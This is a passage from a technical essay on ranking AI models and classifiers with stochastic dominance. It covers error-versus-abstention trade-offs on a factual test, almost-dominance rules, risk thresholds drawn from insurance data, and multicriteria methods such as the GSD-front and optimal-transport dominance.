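| Opus, Argon | Opus | 1.1 | 53% | neither |
| Carbon, Argon | Carbon | 3.9 | 80% | neither |

Fable first-order dominates both Opus and Astra. Astra's exact accuracy is uncertain, but even at 77% it would get about 13.6% of questions wrong, more than Fable's 12%. The order of Astra and Opus is unresolved. If Astra's accuracy is above about 70.6%, it makes fewer errors than Opus and first-order dominates it. If it is below about 67.3%, Opus is better for everyone with λ ≥ 1. Between those figures, the two are incomparable. One more published percentage would settle which case applies.

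Only Fable, Carbon and Argon remain in contention. On these figures, Fable is best for evaluators with λ below 2.8, Carbon between 2.8 and 3.9, and Argon above that. Carbon's range is narrow, and its upper end is imprecise. Rounding in the published percentages could put the switch from Carbon to Argon anywhere from about 3.3 to 5.3, and sampling error adds further uncertainty.

The score assigned to a wrong answer also changes some comparisons. If a wrong answer scores −1, Opus and Argon are incomparable, because Opus is slightly better at λ = 1 but Argon makes far fewer errors. If it scores −2, Argon second-order dominates Opus. If it scores −1/4, Carbon no longer dominates Opus, because evaluators with λ between 1/4 and 0.6 now count as risk-averse and prefer Opus.

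An evaluator should also compare each model with using no model, which is worth zero at every λ. A model is worse than no model once λ exceeds c/w, which is about 3.8 for Opus, 6.6 for Fable, 12.6 for Carbon and 23 for Argon. Someone who needs 90% confidence (λ = 9) and must use every answer a model gives would therefore do better with no model than with Fable, the most accurate of the five.

### What the switching points take for granted

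These comparisons hold each model's willingness to answer fixed, but users can often change it. Artificial Analysis lists Carbon's rate as 4% at medium effort, slightly below Argon's, and 11% at high effort. If Carbon at medium effort also gets at least 48% of questions right, it first-order dominates Argon, and even the most cautious evaluator can drop Argon. Stating a threshold in the test, as Kalai and colleagues proposed, might change Fable's answers too. A fair comparison for a deployer with λ = 9 would require telling each model about the 90% threshold and then measuring c and w again.

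The switching point between two models also depends on the questions. On the older question set, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives Argon an accuracy of 50% and a rate of 15%, so Argon was wrong on 7.5% of questions. On the current set it is wrong on about 2.1%. Artificial Analysis had removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected ambiguous or mistaken ones, and it warns against comparing scores across the two versions. A deployer whose questions differ from these should expect a different switching point.

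### How the published scores price an error

The test's headline number is the net score. When the test launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) described this score as one point for a correct answer, minus one for a wrong answer and zero for declining, which is λ = 1, or a threshold of 50%. That is stricter than plain accuracy but lenient for medicine or law. The net score can also hide large differences between models. On the older question set, Argon scored 42 and GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 43, although GPT-6 Astra was wrong about two and a half times as often. Their scores were close because their switching point, the λ at which the two models are equal, was about 1.1, near the net score's λ of 1.

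The hallucination rate is a poor basis for ranking by itself. A model can reach 0% by never answering, and on the older set, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in a small model called MiniCPM5-1B. The rate can even contradict first-order dominance. Fable has a higher rate than Opus, 57% compared with 50%, although it is wrong less often. This happens because the rate divides wrong answers by all the questions a model didn't answer correctly, and Fable has fewer such questions.

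This flaw also affects the firm's Intelligence Index, where the test's 10% and 5% weights contribute 10c + 5(1 − rate) points. The formula doesn't correspond to any fixed λ. Near Argon's results, changing a declined question to a wrong answer lowers the score about as much as changing it to a correct answer raises it. Near Opus's results, the loss is about five times the gain.

For a model with results like Fable's, an improvement can lower the index score. Fable's 79% accuracy and 57% hallucination rate earn it about 10.0 points. Suppose a new version answered 85% correctly, still got 12% wrong and declined only 3%. Every evaluator who values correct answers would prefer it, but its hallucination rate would rise to 12/15, or 80%, and its contribution to the index would fall to 9.5 points. Replacing declined answers with correct ones lowers the score whenever w is greater than 2(1 − c)²,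 so the problem mostly affects very accurate models that seldom decline. The weights that Artificial Analysis (2026) published in June, 8% and 4%, have the same two-to-one ratio and so the same problem. Half a point matters because Carbon and Opus, at 60 and 59, were one point apart on the whole index in November. Using w instead of the rate would fix this, because a formula that adds points for c and subtracts them for w can never rank a model below one that it first-order dominates.

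## Which extreme risk attitudes may be set aside?

A model cannot strictly dominate another if its worst score is even slightly lower, however high its other scores are. Even if D's worst score were 59, one point below A's, D would not dominate A under either rule.

*Preferred by "All" and Preferred by "Most" Decision Makers* (Leshno and Levy, 2002) gives a starker example. One option pays a million dollars with probability 0.99 and nothing otherwise, and the other pays one dollar for certain. Leshno and Levy doubted that anyone would take the dollar, but neither option dominates, because someone with no use for money beyond the first dollar would prefer the certain dollar. In a second example, one option pays 9, 15, 30 or 1,000,000 dollars with equal chances, and the other pays 5, 20, 25 or 30. The running totals from the worst payoff upwards are 9, 24, 54 and 1,000,054 for the first option,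 and 5, 25, 50 and 80 for the second. The first option doesn't second-order dominate because it is one dollar behind at the second step. Leshno and Levy proposed excluding the most extreme utility functions and checking whether everyone else prefers the same option.

### Almost first-order dominance

Their rule limits how much the value of an extra point may vary along the scale. For a chosen number ε between 0 and 1/2, it admits a utility function only if the function's steepest slope is at most 1/ε − 1 times its shallowest. At ε = 0.4 the slope may vary by a factor of 1.5, at 0.2 by a factor of 4, and at 0.01 by a factor of 99. As ε approaches 0, the restriction disappears and the rule becomes strict dominance. As ε approaches 1/2, the factor falls to 1, which leaves only risk-neutral evaluators, who rank by the mean.

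Checking this condition requires only two areas between the cumulative curves of X and Y. Let N be the area where the comparison goes against X, and P the area where it favours X. The violation ratio is N/(N + P), and X almost first-order dominates Y when this ratio is at most ε.

This holds because the difference in average utility is the area between the curves, weighted at each score by the utility function's slope. The least favourable evaluator for X has the steepest slope, M, wherever X is behind and the shallowest, m, wherever it is ahead. The difference is then mP − MN, which is non-negative when M/m is at most P/N. Since P/N = 1/(violation ratio) − 1, X is at least as good as Y for every admitted evaluator if the violation ratio is at most ε. If the ratio is higher, some admitted evaluator prefers Y.

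When tasks are equally common, the sorted scores give the same ratio. D's scores minus A's, rank by rank, are −40, +10, +20, +10 and +20. The absolute differences sum to 100 points, of which 40 favor A, so the violation ratio is 0.40. D is therefore at least as good as A for every evaluator whose marginal value varies by a factor of 1.5 or less. This limit is exact, as the evaluator who subtracts k for each point below a pass mark shows. With the mark at 60, D loses 8k on average and A loses nothing. The preference reverses at k = 1/2, where a point below the mark is worth one and a half times a point above it.

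A violation ratio of 0.40 is high for "almost" dominance. The claim that D almost dominates A excludes evaluators who value points below 60 twice as much as points above it, which is hardly an extreme attitude. If D's worst score were 59, its violation ratio would be 1/61, or 0.016, and an evaluator would have to value some points more than 60 times as much as others to reject D. In the million-dollar example, the corresponding factor is about 99 million.

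The rule also excludes people who are not especially cautious. The marketing team that discards every draft scoring 80 or less gets no value from an extra point below 80. Its utility function has zero slope there, so no positive ε admits it, although the team's preference makes sense. On a scale that starts at zero, the rule also excludes the logarithm, a standard utility function in economics, because its slope grows without limit near zero. Leshno and Levy acknowledged that whether to call such functions extreme is "rather subjective".

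### What a ratio below one-half means

The difference between the means, Δ, is P − N, and the total area between the curves, T, is P + N. The violation ratio is therefore

N/(N + P) = (T − Δ)/(2T) = ½(1 − Δ/T).

For D and A, Δ is 4 and T is 20, which gives 0.40 again. The ratio is below one-half exactly when X has the higher mean. With a threshold of one-half, "D almost dominates A" therefore means only that D has the higher mean. The claim includes information about risk only if the threshold is lower.

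Baíllo, Cárcamo and Mora-Corral (2024), in *Tests for almost stochastic dominance*, describe each pair by Δ and T. They also distinguish two uses of ε that earlier work had blurred. One is the actual violation ratio between two distributions, which they call the minimum violation ratio and which depends only on the scores. The other is the threshold someone is willing to accept, and this determines which evaluators count. If a pair has an actual ratio of 0.01, reporting only that it passes a threshold of 0.05 hides that it would also pass a much stricter one.

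### The squared ratio in machine-learning software

Machine learning researchers mostly use a different measure, which del Barrio and colleagues proposed in 2018. It squares the gap between the two models' quantiles at each rank, then calculates the share that goes against the claimed dominance. Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2022) built it into *deep-significance*, a software package for comparing learning algorithms. They illustrate the need for it with two methods of training a model to label parts of speech, Adam and RMSprop. Over thousands of runs, Adam had the higher mean accuracy (92.2% against 91.9%) and the higher minimum, but RMSprop had the higher median and maximum, so neither strictly dominated.

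For D and A, the squared gaps are 1,600, 100, 400, 100 and 400. Only the first favors A, so D's squared ratio is 1,600/2,600, or 0.615, and A's is 1,000/2,600, or 0.385. At a threshold of one-half, D almost dominates A by area, but A almost dominates D by squares. In the table below, the first model in each pair has the higher mean, and both ratios measure the violation against that model.

| Pair | Area ratio | Marginal value may vary by a factor of | Squared ratio |
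|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0 | any | 0 |
| A over C | 0.40 | 1.5 | 0.286 |
| C over B | 0.25 | 3 | 0.167 |
| D over A | 0.40 | 1.5 | 0.615 |
| D over B | 0.27 | 2.7 | 0.360 |
| D over C | 0.29 | 2.5 | 0.308 |

The area ratio weights every point of difference equally and corresponds to a specific class of evaluators. The squared ratio measures the share of the distance between two distributions that lies on the wrong side and squares each gap, so D's 40-point deficit counts sixteen times as much as a 10-point lead.

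Squaring the differences magnifies large gains as well as large losses, so it isn't a reliable way to allow for caution. Suppose one model scores 40, 50, 50, 60 and 60, and another scores 30, 30, 40, 40 and 100. The first has the higher mean and second-order dominates the second, so every evaluator who isn't risk-seeking should prefer it. But after squaring, the second model's single 40-point lead outweighs its four deficits, and its squared ratio is only 0.385.

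The squared ratio can rank models in a circle. Take three models that score 51, 61, 66; 48, 63, 68; and 50, 60, 70 on three equally common tasks. At a threshold of one-half, the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first. At lower thresholds, circles involve more models but are still possible. No class of evaluators could agree on a circular ranking, because anyone who maximizes average utility and prefers the first model to the second and the second to the third must also prefer the first to the third. Unlike a threshold on the area ratio, a threshold on the squared ratio therefore can't be translated into a limit on risk attitudes.

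Ulmer and colleagues recommend a threshold of 0.2 for the significance test built on this ratio because, in simulations, it gave an acceptable balance between declaring false winners and missing real ones. This reason concerns the test's reliability and is irrelevant to how much harm an evaluator should tolerate. Their scores also come from repeated training runs, which a researcher can discard if they fail, unlike a harmful answer that a deployed model has already given a user.

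Nitsure and colleagues see having to fix a threshold as a shortcoming, especially when there are many models, because it is hard to find one value that ranks them all consistently.

### Almost second-order dominance

Leshno and Levy also relaxed second-order dominance. Among evaluators who are not risk-seeking, they limited how much the curvature of the utility function, −u″, can vary, so that it is at most 1/ε − 1 times as large at one score as at any other. This excludes the evaluator who values every point up to a cap and none beyond it, because that utility function bends only at the cap. To test whether X dominates Y, they compared the area between the cumulative curves in the region where X had both the larger shortfall and the higher cumulative curve with the total area between the curves. They also required X's mean to be at least as high as Y's.

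Tzeng, Huang and Shih (2013), in *Revisiting Almost Second-Degree Stochastic Dominance*, showed by a counterexample that this test does not match the class of evaluators it was meant for. With four equally likely outcomes, their two options are:

| Option | Outcomes | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2, 2, 2, 5 | 2.75 |
| Y | 1, 3, 3, 3 | 2.5 |

Under the first definition, the violation is 1/4 out of a total area of 5/4, a ratio of 1/5. Everyone whose utility function varies in curvature by a factor of 4 or less should then prefer X. But Tzeng and colleagues constructed a utility function with a curvature of 4 between 2.5 and 4 and a curvature of 1 elsewhere. Its expected utility is 3/16 higher for Y than for X.

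The mistake was to measure the violation between the cumulative curves. Slopes weight the gaps between those curves, but curvature weights the gaps between shortfall curves, which are the areas under the cumulative curves. Tzeng and colleagues therefore computed the violation ratio from the shortfall curves and kept the condition on the means. In their example, the shortfall curves enclose an area of 3/16 against X and 5/16 in its favour, so the correct ratio is 3/8, and X is better only if curvature varies by a factor of no more than 5/3. They proved that the repaired condition holds exactly when every evaluator in the class agrees.

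Under the original definition, almost first-order dominance implied almost second-order dominance. *A note on almost stochastic dominance*, by Guo, Zhu and colleagues, points out that this is no longer true under the repaired definition. For example, D almost first-order dominates A at 0.40, but the ratio from the shortfall curves is 0.90 against D, far above any allowed threshold. The implication fails because the second-order rule admits some utility functions that the first-order rule excludes, such as those that bend evenly all the way up the scale but have a slope near zero at the top.

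A doesn't almost second-order dominate D either. Its ratio is only 0.10, but its mean is lower than D's, so the risk-neutral evaluators in the class prefer D. Nitsure and colleagues' version of the second-order rule squares the gaps between the areas under the quantile curves and has no separate condition on the means. Under that version, A's ratio is just 0.056, so A comes very close to dominating D despite its lower mean.

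Limiting how unevenly a utility function bends can still leave in functions that are extremely risk-averse. *Almost Stochastic Dominance for Most Risk-Averse Decision Makers* (2020) proposes a condition that can exclude them, and presents this as an advantage over the existing second-order rules.

### Setting aside the risk-seekers instead

Other rules keep every cautious evaluator and limit only how risk-seeking the rest may be. *Between First- and Second-Order Stochastic Dominance* (Müller, Scarsini and colleagues, 2017) develops a continuous range of such rules for people who are mostly risk-averse but can't claim to dislike every risk, for example because they have a target to reach. Mao and Wang (2022) also consider the first- and second-order rules often too coarse, because neither captures a utility function that is convex only over part of the scale.

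The rules depend on a number γ between 0 and 1. An extra point at any score must be worth at least γ times an extra point at any higher score. Setting γ = 0 admits everyone who prefers higher scores, which gives first-order dominance. Setting γ = 1 requires that an extra point never be worth more at a higher score, which gives second-order dominance. For values in between, X dominates Y if, up to every score t, the area between their cumulative score distributions that counts against X is at most γ times the area that counts in its favour.

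For A and C, the area between the cumulative curves is 6 in A's favour below 70 and 4 against it above 80. A therefore dominates C when γ is at least 2/3, which covers evaluators for whom no point is worth more than one and a half times a point lower down. This is more informative than second-order dominance alone, because it includes mildly risk-seeking evaluators. The intermediate rules can't rank D and A. They always include both extremely cautious and risk-neutral evaluators, who disagree here because D has a lower worst score but a higher mean.

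γ is not the only possible limit. As Mao, Wang and Zhao (2026) explain, a 2020 rule by Huang and colleagues restricts absolute risk aversion, which is the utility function's curvature divided by its slope. Under that restriction, A stays ahead of C as long as the value of a point grows by no more than about 15% for every ten points up the scale. Mao and colleagues note that several such conditions are reasonable and that common utility functions often satisfy more than one. An evaluator who chooses between them is choosing how to describe the people to exclude.

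### Estimating the threshold from people's choices

Leshno and Levy wrote that ε is "determined subjectively", but they also suggested an experiment. Researchers would offer people two gambles that strict dominance can't rank, then gradually raise the best payoff of one until, say, 95% of people chose it. The violation ratio at that point would be an estimate of what most people accept.

Levy, Leshno and a colleague later ran experiments with 400 subjects. For some pairs of gambles, every subject chose the same option, although neither strict dominance nor a comparison of means and variances could rank the two. The researchers used the choices to define a narrower set of preferences that people actually show. Their results hardly changed with the size of the payoffs or the structure of the gambles. This is good evidence that the strict rules allow for attitudes that are at least very rare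 when people choose between gambles.

Real insurance purchases provide evidence about acceptable risk. Suppose a customer can pay an extra $20 to reduce the deductible, the part of a loss that the customer must cover, by $500, and the chance of a claim is 1%. Keeping the high deductible would cost $5 on average instead of $20. It would cost $480 more in 1% of cases and $20 less in the rest, so its violation ratio compared with the low deductible is 4.8/24.6, or about 0.20. If the customer still buys the low deductible, a threshold of 0.20 is too lenient to represent them. Each such purchase therefore sets an upper limit on the acceptable ratio.

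Economists applied this kind of reasoning to automobile theft insurance in 2021. The threshold could be no higher than 0.0014 to represent every policyholder in their sample who had chosen a low deductible, 0.0405 to represent 99% of them, and 0.0732 to represent 95%. Read as first-order area ratios, these thresholds let the value of a dollar vary by factors of about 713, 24 and 13. The thresholds are upper limits, so the acceptable ratios may be lower.

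In the four-model example, strict first-order dominance leaves some pairs unranked, and none of them comes near these thresholds. Their area ratios run from 0.25 to 0.40. For D to almost dominate A, D's worst score would have to rise from 20 to about 55.3 under the 95% threshold, 57.5 under the 99% threshold and 59.9 under the threshold for everyone.

The same is true of the language models on the test of factual knowledge. If correct, declined and wrong answers are equally spaced, the violation ratio against the model that is right more often is 1/(1 + λ*), where λ* is the switching point between the two models. The ratio is 0.26 for Fable over Carbon (λ* = 2.8) and 0.20 for Carbon over Argon (λ* = 3.9). A pair of models would meet even the 95% insurance threshold only with a switching point of about 12.7, which corresponds to an evaluator who wants an answer only when it is at least 93%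 likely to be right.

### From money to harm

There are good reasons not to apply the insurance thresholds directly to AI, since people's attitudes may not carry over from one setting to another. Economists who asked people hypothetical questions about several kinds of diminishing marginal utility, including attitudes to risk and to inequality, concluded that no single curvature could describe them all. Schneider and Sutter (2026), in *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior*, discuss why measured risk aversion often fails to explain what people do outside experiments. One possible reason is measurement error. Another, they suggest, is the focus on risk aversion alone, when other attitudes may matter too, such as prudence, which can lead people to save more when their future income is uncertain.

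A more basic difficulty is that money has a natural unit and harm from an AI model usually doesn't. In the earlier pair of models, one fails harmfully on 10% of tasks and the other fails harmlessly on 25%. If a pass scores 100, a harmless failure 50 and a harmful failure 0, the violation ratio against the first model is 0.40. If a harmful failure scored 45 instead, the ratio would fall to 0.0625 and the first model would meet the 95% insurance threshold. If it scored −100, the ratio would rise to 0.67 and the second model would have the higher mean. An evaluator can't sensibly borrow a threshold from insurance without first deciding how many harmless failures are as bad as one harmful failure, and that decision alone may settle the comparison.

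The losses also differ in size and in who bears them. Car owners choosing a deductible risk a limited sum of their own money, so their choices are weak evidence of how they would weigh a wrong drug dose. In a hospital, the administrator chooses the model but the patients bear the harm, so even a perfect measurement of the administrator's risk attitude would omit the patients' attitudes.

Experiments can help to show how many people hold an extreme attitude, but whether to exclude them is a judgement about whose caution should count. In the insurance data, leaving out the most cautious 1% raises the acceptable threshold 29-fold, so a very small group can determine the result. Leshno and Levy wrote for investors, who can ignore a ranking that doesn't suit them and choose another portfolio. Patients often have no such choice, and the most cautious among them may be those for whom an error is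 most dangerous. A hospital can safely disregard someone who would take one dollar over a 99% chance of a million, but it would need a much better reason to disregard a patient who thinks that points below 60 matter twice as much as points above it.

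## What if models are judged on several metrics at once?

Deployers usually care about price, speed or safety as well as quality. Suppose that a task costs 3 cents with model A, 1 cent with B, 2 cents with C and 4 cents with D. An evaluator must then weigh score against price, as well as a model's good tasks against its bad ones. Evaluators usually either combine the metrics into a weighted sum or list the Pareto set, which contains every model for which no other model is at least as good on all metrics and better on at least one.

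### What weighted sums and Pareto sets assume

If an evaluator subtracts w points from a model's mean score for each cent it costs per task, A is worth 72 − 3w, B 66 − w, C 70 − 2w and D 76 − 4w. D is best when w is below 3, C when it is between 3 and 4, and B when it is above 4. No value of w puts A first, because A beats D only if w is above 4 and beats C only if w is below 2. But a deployer who can spend up to 3 cents per task, gains nothing by spending less, and goes by the mean score should choose A. A weighted sum can't express this preference because it subtracts the same amount for every cent. It also uses mean scores, so it treats the evaluator as risk-neutral.

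In a large index, the weights can also depend on how many similar tests are included. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, collected developer-reported scores on 148 benchmarks and placed them on a common scale of ability. They then duplicated some of the benchmarks, which moved models by an average of 1.95 places in a ranking that weighted every entry equally. Giving less weight to entries with similar descriptions cut the movement to 0.63 places. However, the similarity of two benchmarks doesn't show how much a deployer values what they measure.

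The Pareto set requires no weights. *Statistical Multicriteria Benchmarking via the GSD-Front* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2024) defines it for comparisons over many datasets. A method drops out only if some competitor beats it on every dataset, by being at least as good on every metric and strictly better on at least one. All four models in the example stay in. Because this comparison ignores how large the differences are and how often they occur, one favourable dataset can keep a poor method in the set. With thousands of tasks, hardly any model would drop out.

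Another option is to let the metrics vote. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, tried this on results from HELM MMLU, which tests language models on 57 exam subjects. In formal logic, the three metrics ranked three models as follows:

| Metric | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Speed | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Brevity | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

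GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 by two metrics to one, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 by two to one, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 by two to one. Gordienko and colleagues found circles like this in 51 of the 57 subjects. Averaging each model's ranks avoids circles, but in 44 subjects, adding one more model reversed the order of two others. The mean win rate has the same weakness.

They also proved that majority voting works well when the metrics' rankings have certain structures. In one of these, the models can be arranged on a line so that each metric ranks one model highest and ranks the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. Of 3,486 combinations of models and metrics, 1,426 had this structure in every subject. A deployer can check for it before relying on a vote. But majority voting ignores the size of a lead, so a one-point lead counts the same as a forty-point lead.

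### Generalized stochastic dominance

Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues (2023) extended dominance to several metrics in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance*. They developed the method to compare classifiers, programs that sort items into categories, but it works for anything with scores. It assumes only what every evaluator should accept about the metrics.

Suppose the metrics are accuracy and speed, and that speed is only slow, medium or fast. The procedure has four steps:

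1. Rank results wherever the metrics agree. An accuracy of 0.90 with fast speed is better than 0.80 with medium speed. But 0.90 with slow speed and 0.80 with fast speed stay unranked. This is the ordinal relation.
2. Rank improvements by size where that is possible. Going from 0.70 and slow to 0.90 and fast is a larger improvement than going from 0.75 to 0.85 at medium speed, because it gains more accuracy and covers a wider range of speeds. This is the relation on differences, in the form that the 2024 paper uses when only some metrics have meaningful differences.
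3. Collect all the compatible utility functions, which are those that give better results a higher value and larger improvements a larger gain in value.
4. Say that X dominates Y if X's average utility over the datasets is at least as high as Y's under every compatible utility function.

Nobody has to decide how much accuracy a faster answer is worth. Some compatible utility functions give most weight to speed and others to accuracy, and X must do at least as well under all of them.

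There are infinitely many such functions, but only their values at the observed results matter. A computer can therefore check them all with a linear program, a standard method for finding the smallest or largest value of a weighted sum under linear constraints. The unknowns are the utilities of the observed results, with 0 for the worst possible result and 1 for the best, and each ranking from the first two steps becomes a constraint. The program finds the utilities that minimize X's average lead over Y. If that smallest lead is at least zero, X dominates Y. The number of constraints can grow with the fourth power of the number of distinct results, because the program may have to compare every pair of improvements.

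Jansen and colleagues' 2024 paper illustrates the method with three classifiers and four equally common datasets:

| Dataset | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70, slow | 0.75, slow | 0.99, slow |
| 2 | 0.80, medium | 0.85, fast | 0.91, fast |
| 3 | 0.90, fast | 0.91, fast | 0.85, fast |
| 4 | 0.95, slow | 0.96, slow | 0.75, slow |

C2 beats C1 on every dataset. C3 is better than C2 on Datasets 1 and 2 but worse on Datasets 3 and 4, so the Pareto set is {C2, C3}. Now ignore which dataset each result came from. C2 and C3 both score 0.75 and slow once, 0.85 and fast once, and 0.91 and fast once. C2's remaining result is 0.96 and slow, while C3's is 0.99 and slow. The difference in their average utilities is therefore

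¼ [u(0.99, slow) − u(0.96, slow)],

which is positive for everyone who prefers higher accuracy. C3 dominates C2, and only C3 remains undominated.

The method excludes C2 because it treats the datasets as interchangeable. The relation on differences does not affect this result. C2 is still the better choice for a deployer whose work resembles Dataset 4, where it scores 0.96 and C3 scores 0.75.

Jansen and colleagues call the set of undominated models under this rule the GSD-front and prove that it always lies inside the Pareto set. Adding or removing other models doesn't change how the rule compares two models, though it can change which of the two has the better average rank.

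### How the choice of scale settles the risk attitude

Suppose an evaluator uses the relation on differences to declare that differences in a single metric, such as the 0-to-100 score in the running example, are meaningful. Going from 40 to 50 then counts as the same improvement as going from 80 to 90, so every compatible utility function must value the two equally. The same applies to any two equal steps, so the function must be a straight line. Only risk-neutral evaluators remain in the comparison, and the method ranks models by their means.

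If the evaluator instead says that only the order of the scores matters, one improvement counts as larger than another only when it covers the other's whole range. Going from 40 to 90 is a larger improvement than going from 50 to 80, but going from 40 to 50 can't be compared with going from 80 to 90. Every increasing function is consistent with these comparisons, so the method becomes first-order dominance. Jansen and colleagues (2023) note both extremes, in more general terms, as special cases.

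Second-order dominance lies between them, and neither declaration produces it. An evaluator could obtain it by adding a rule that a gain of a given size counts for at least as much lower down the scale. For the four models, leaving price aside, the three choices give:

| What the evaluator declares about the score | Who counts | Undominated models |
|---|---|---|
| Equal differences have equal value | Risk-neutral evaluators | D |
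| Equal differences are worth at least as much lower down | Evaluators who are not risk-seeking | A, D |
| Only the order matters | Everyone who prefers higher scores | A, C, D |

Answering yes to the question "Are differences in accuracy meaningful?" excludes every cautious evaluator, because it treats an extra point as equally valuable at every score. Most people would answer yes, since 90% is as far above 80% as 80% is above 70%, but this shows only that accuracy has a consistent unit. An extra point can still be worth more at some scores than at others, just as an extra dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one.

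The exclusion is complete only when the observed scores are close enough together to determine the line. If the only scores were 0, 40 and 100, the method would require only that the step from 40 to 100 be worth more than the step from 0 to 40, so a score of 40 could be worth anything up to half as much as a score of 100. In the running example, the scores determine the line exactly.

With several metrics, all with meaningful differences, the same reasoning shows that the compatible utility functions are all weighted sums of the metrics with positive weights. One model then dominates another exactly when its average is at least as good on every metric. If both score and price count this way, all four models are undominated. Jansen and colleagues describe undominated models as potentially optimal in expectation, but A is a counterexample, because some rival beats it under any given weights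 even though no single rival beats it under all of them.

The choice of scale can greatly affect the result. Jansen and colleagues (2023) compared eight classifiers on 16 datasets by accuracy and two measures of the quality of the predicted probabilities. When they treated the sizes of differences in all three metrics as meaningful, gradient boosting, a method that builds many small decision trees in sequence, dominated the other seven. When they treated the metrics as purely ordinal, only two of the 28 pairs of classifiers were comparable, and there was no clear winner.

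They take this as a sign that ignoring the size of differences loses relevant information. But some of the extra order comes from excluding cautious evaluators. In their published scores, gradient boosting has the highest average accuracy at 85.3%, followed by random forests at 84.8%. Gradient boosting did worst on a dataset of liver patients, where it scored 60.6%. Ridge regression, a simpler linear method, scored 62.9% on that dataset, its lowest score on any of them. An evaluator who judges each model by its worst score would therefore prefer ridge regression to gradient boosting, the "clear best classifier".

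### What the front found in practice

The 2024 paper applied the method to 80 datasets from OpenML, a public platform for machine learning results. Jansen and colleagues compared seven classifiers by accuracy, training time and prediction time. They treated differences in accuracy as meaningful, but sorted the times into ordered categories because running times depend heavily on the computer.

CART, which builds a single decision tree, dominated gradient boosting, logistic regression, GLMNet (a related linear method) and support vector machines, which separate categories by the widest possible margin. The front consisted of CART, random forests and k-nearest neighbours, which labels each item like the most similar known examples. The Pareto set contained all seven methods, so the front was much more informative. Under first-order dominance, no two methods differed significantly.

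CART, a single decision tree, eliminated gradient boosting, although it had lost to gradient boosting in the earlier study. This would surprise most specialists, and it surprised Jansen and colleagues, who checked the scores on OpenML and confirmed the pattern. The earlier study had ignored running time. OpenML also lets users upload results with whatever settings they like, so the scores may not represent each method fairly.

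The front in a sample may differ from the front over all the datasets of interest, so Jansen and colleagues also designed a test. Its null hypothesis is that some competitor dominates a given method. For support vector machines, they rejected dominance by gradient boosting, random forests, k-nearest neighbours and GLMNet at the 5% level, after correcting for multiple comparisons. This result would hold even if up to about 7 of the 80 datasets had come from an entirely different source. That is fairly strong protection against a few odd datasets, but the result covers only these four competitors, and CART dominated support vector machines in the sample.

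In a second experiment, Jansen and colleagues compared a new classifier with five established methods on 62 datasets. They measured accuracy and how well it held up after they had corrupted 20% of the data. They could not rule out, for any of the five, that it dominated the new classifier. The data therefore gave no good reason to think the new classifier adds anything, though this doesn't show that it is worse. Jansen and colleagues recommend the front for screening new methods and say that finding the best one is not its main purpose.

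In *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text*, Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2025) applied the same test to text. They took 50 openings of encyclopedia and news articles and had a language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, continue each one five times, using a different decoding method (a rule for choosing the next word from the model's probabilities) each time. The original human text served as a sixth continuation. They scored all 300 texts with an automatic metric, Q\*Text, and with ratings from 1 to 5 by two people.

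The test rejected dominance over the human text by each of the five decoding methods. Garces Arias and colleagues explain that this does not make human writing superior in an absolute sense, only competitive and possibly preferable in some contexts. The averages tell a stronger story, because the human texts led on all three metrics:

| Source of text | Q\*Text | Rater 1 | Rater 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
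| Human | 47.95 | 3.08 | 3.44 |
| Best decoding method on each metric | 38.66 | 2.70 | 2.68 |

However, the statistical result is fragile. It holds only if at most one of the 50 prompts came from a different source than the rest, but the prompts came from two collections. The two raters were researchers on the study, although they didn't know which text was which.

The comparison still relied on weights, because Q\*Text is itself a weighted combination of coherence, diversity and predictability. Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2024) introduced Q\*Text in *Towards Better Open-Ended Text Generation* and chose its nine parameters to match human ratings as closely as possible. An evaluator using the front doesn't have to weigh Q\*Text against the raters' judgments, but can't change how Q\*Text weighs coherence against diversity.

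### When metrics fail together

Comparing models one metric at a time can hide an important difference between them. Suppose half of model X's summaries are both accurate and readable, and the other half are neither. Half of model Y's summaries are accurate but unreadable, and the other half are readable but inaccurate. Both models are accurate half the time and readable half the time, so they tie on each metric and on every weighted sum of the two.

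Evaluators can still have good reasons to disagree. A reader who needs summaries with no faults can use half of X's and none of Y's. An editor with time to fix one fault in each summary can use all of Y's but only half of X's. If the class of evaluators includes both people, neither model dominates the other.

*Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues, 2024) measures dominance in a way that accounts for such dependence. It uses the fact that X first-order dominates Y on several metrics exactly when each of Y's results can be matched with an equally common result of X that is at least as good on every metric. C3 and C2 have such a matching, which pairs Dataset 1 with Dataset 4 and Dataset 2 with Dataset 3. The two summarizers have none, because each of Y's summaries can be matched only with a faultless summary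 from X, and only half of X's summaries are faultless.

When no perfect matching exists, the method measures how close the best one comes. Each match gets a penalty that depends on how far X falls short on each metric. Optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another, finds the matching with the lowest total penalty. Dividing this total by the lowest total when gaps in both directions count gives a violation ratio between 0 and 1. With one metric and squared shortfalls, the violation ratio is the squared ratio from machine-learning software, so a small value still doesn't identify a class of evaluators who agree.

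Estimating the ratio directly takes a lot of data. The error typically shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d) for n examples and d metrics, so with nine metrics, halving the error takes 512 times as many examples. Rioux and colleagues add a penalty that favours spread-out matchings. This speeds up the computation and makes the error shrink in proportion to n^(−1/2), so four times the data halves it. The penalised ratio only approximates the original, but it gets closer as the penalty shrinks.

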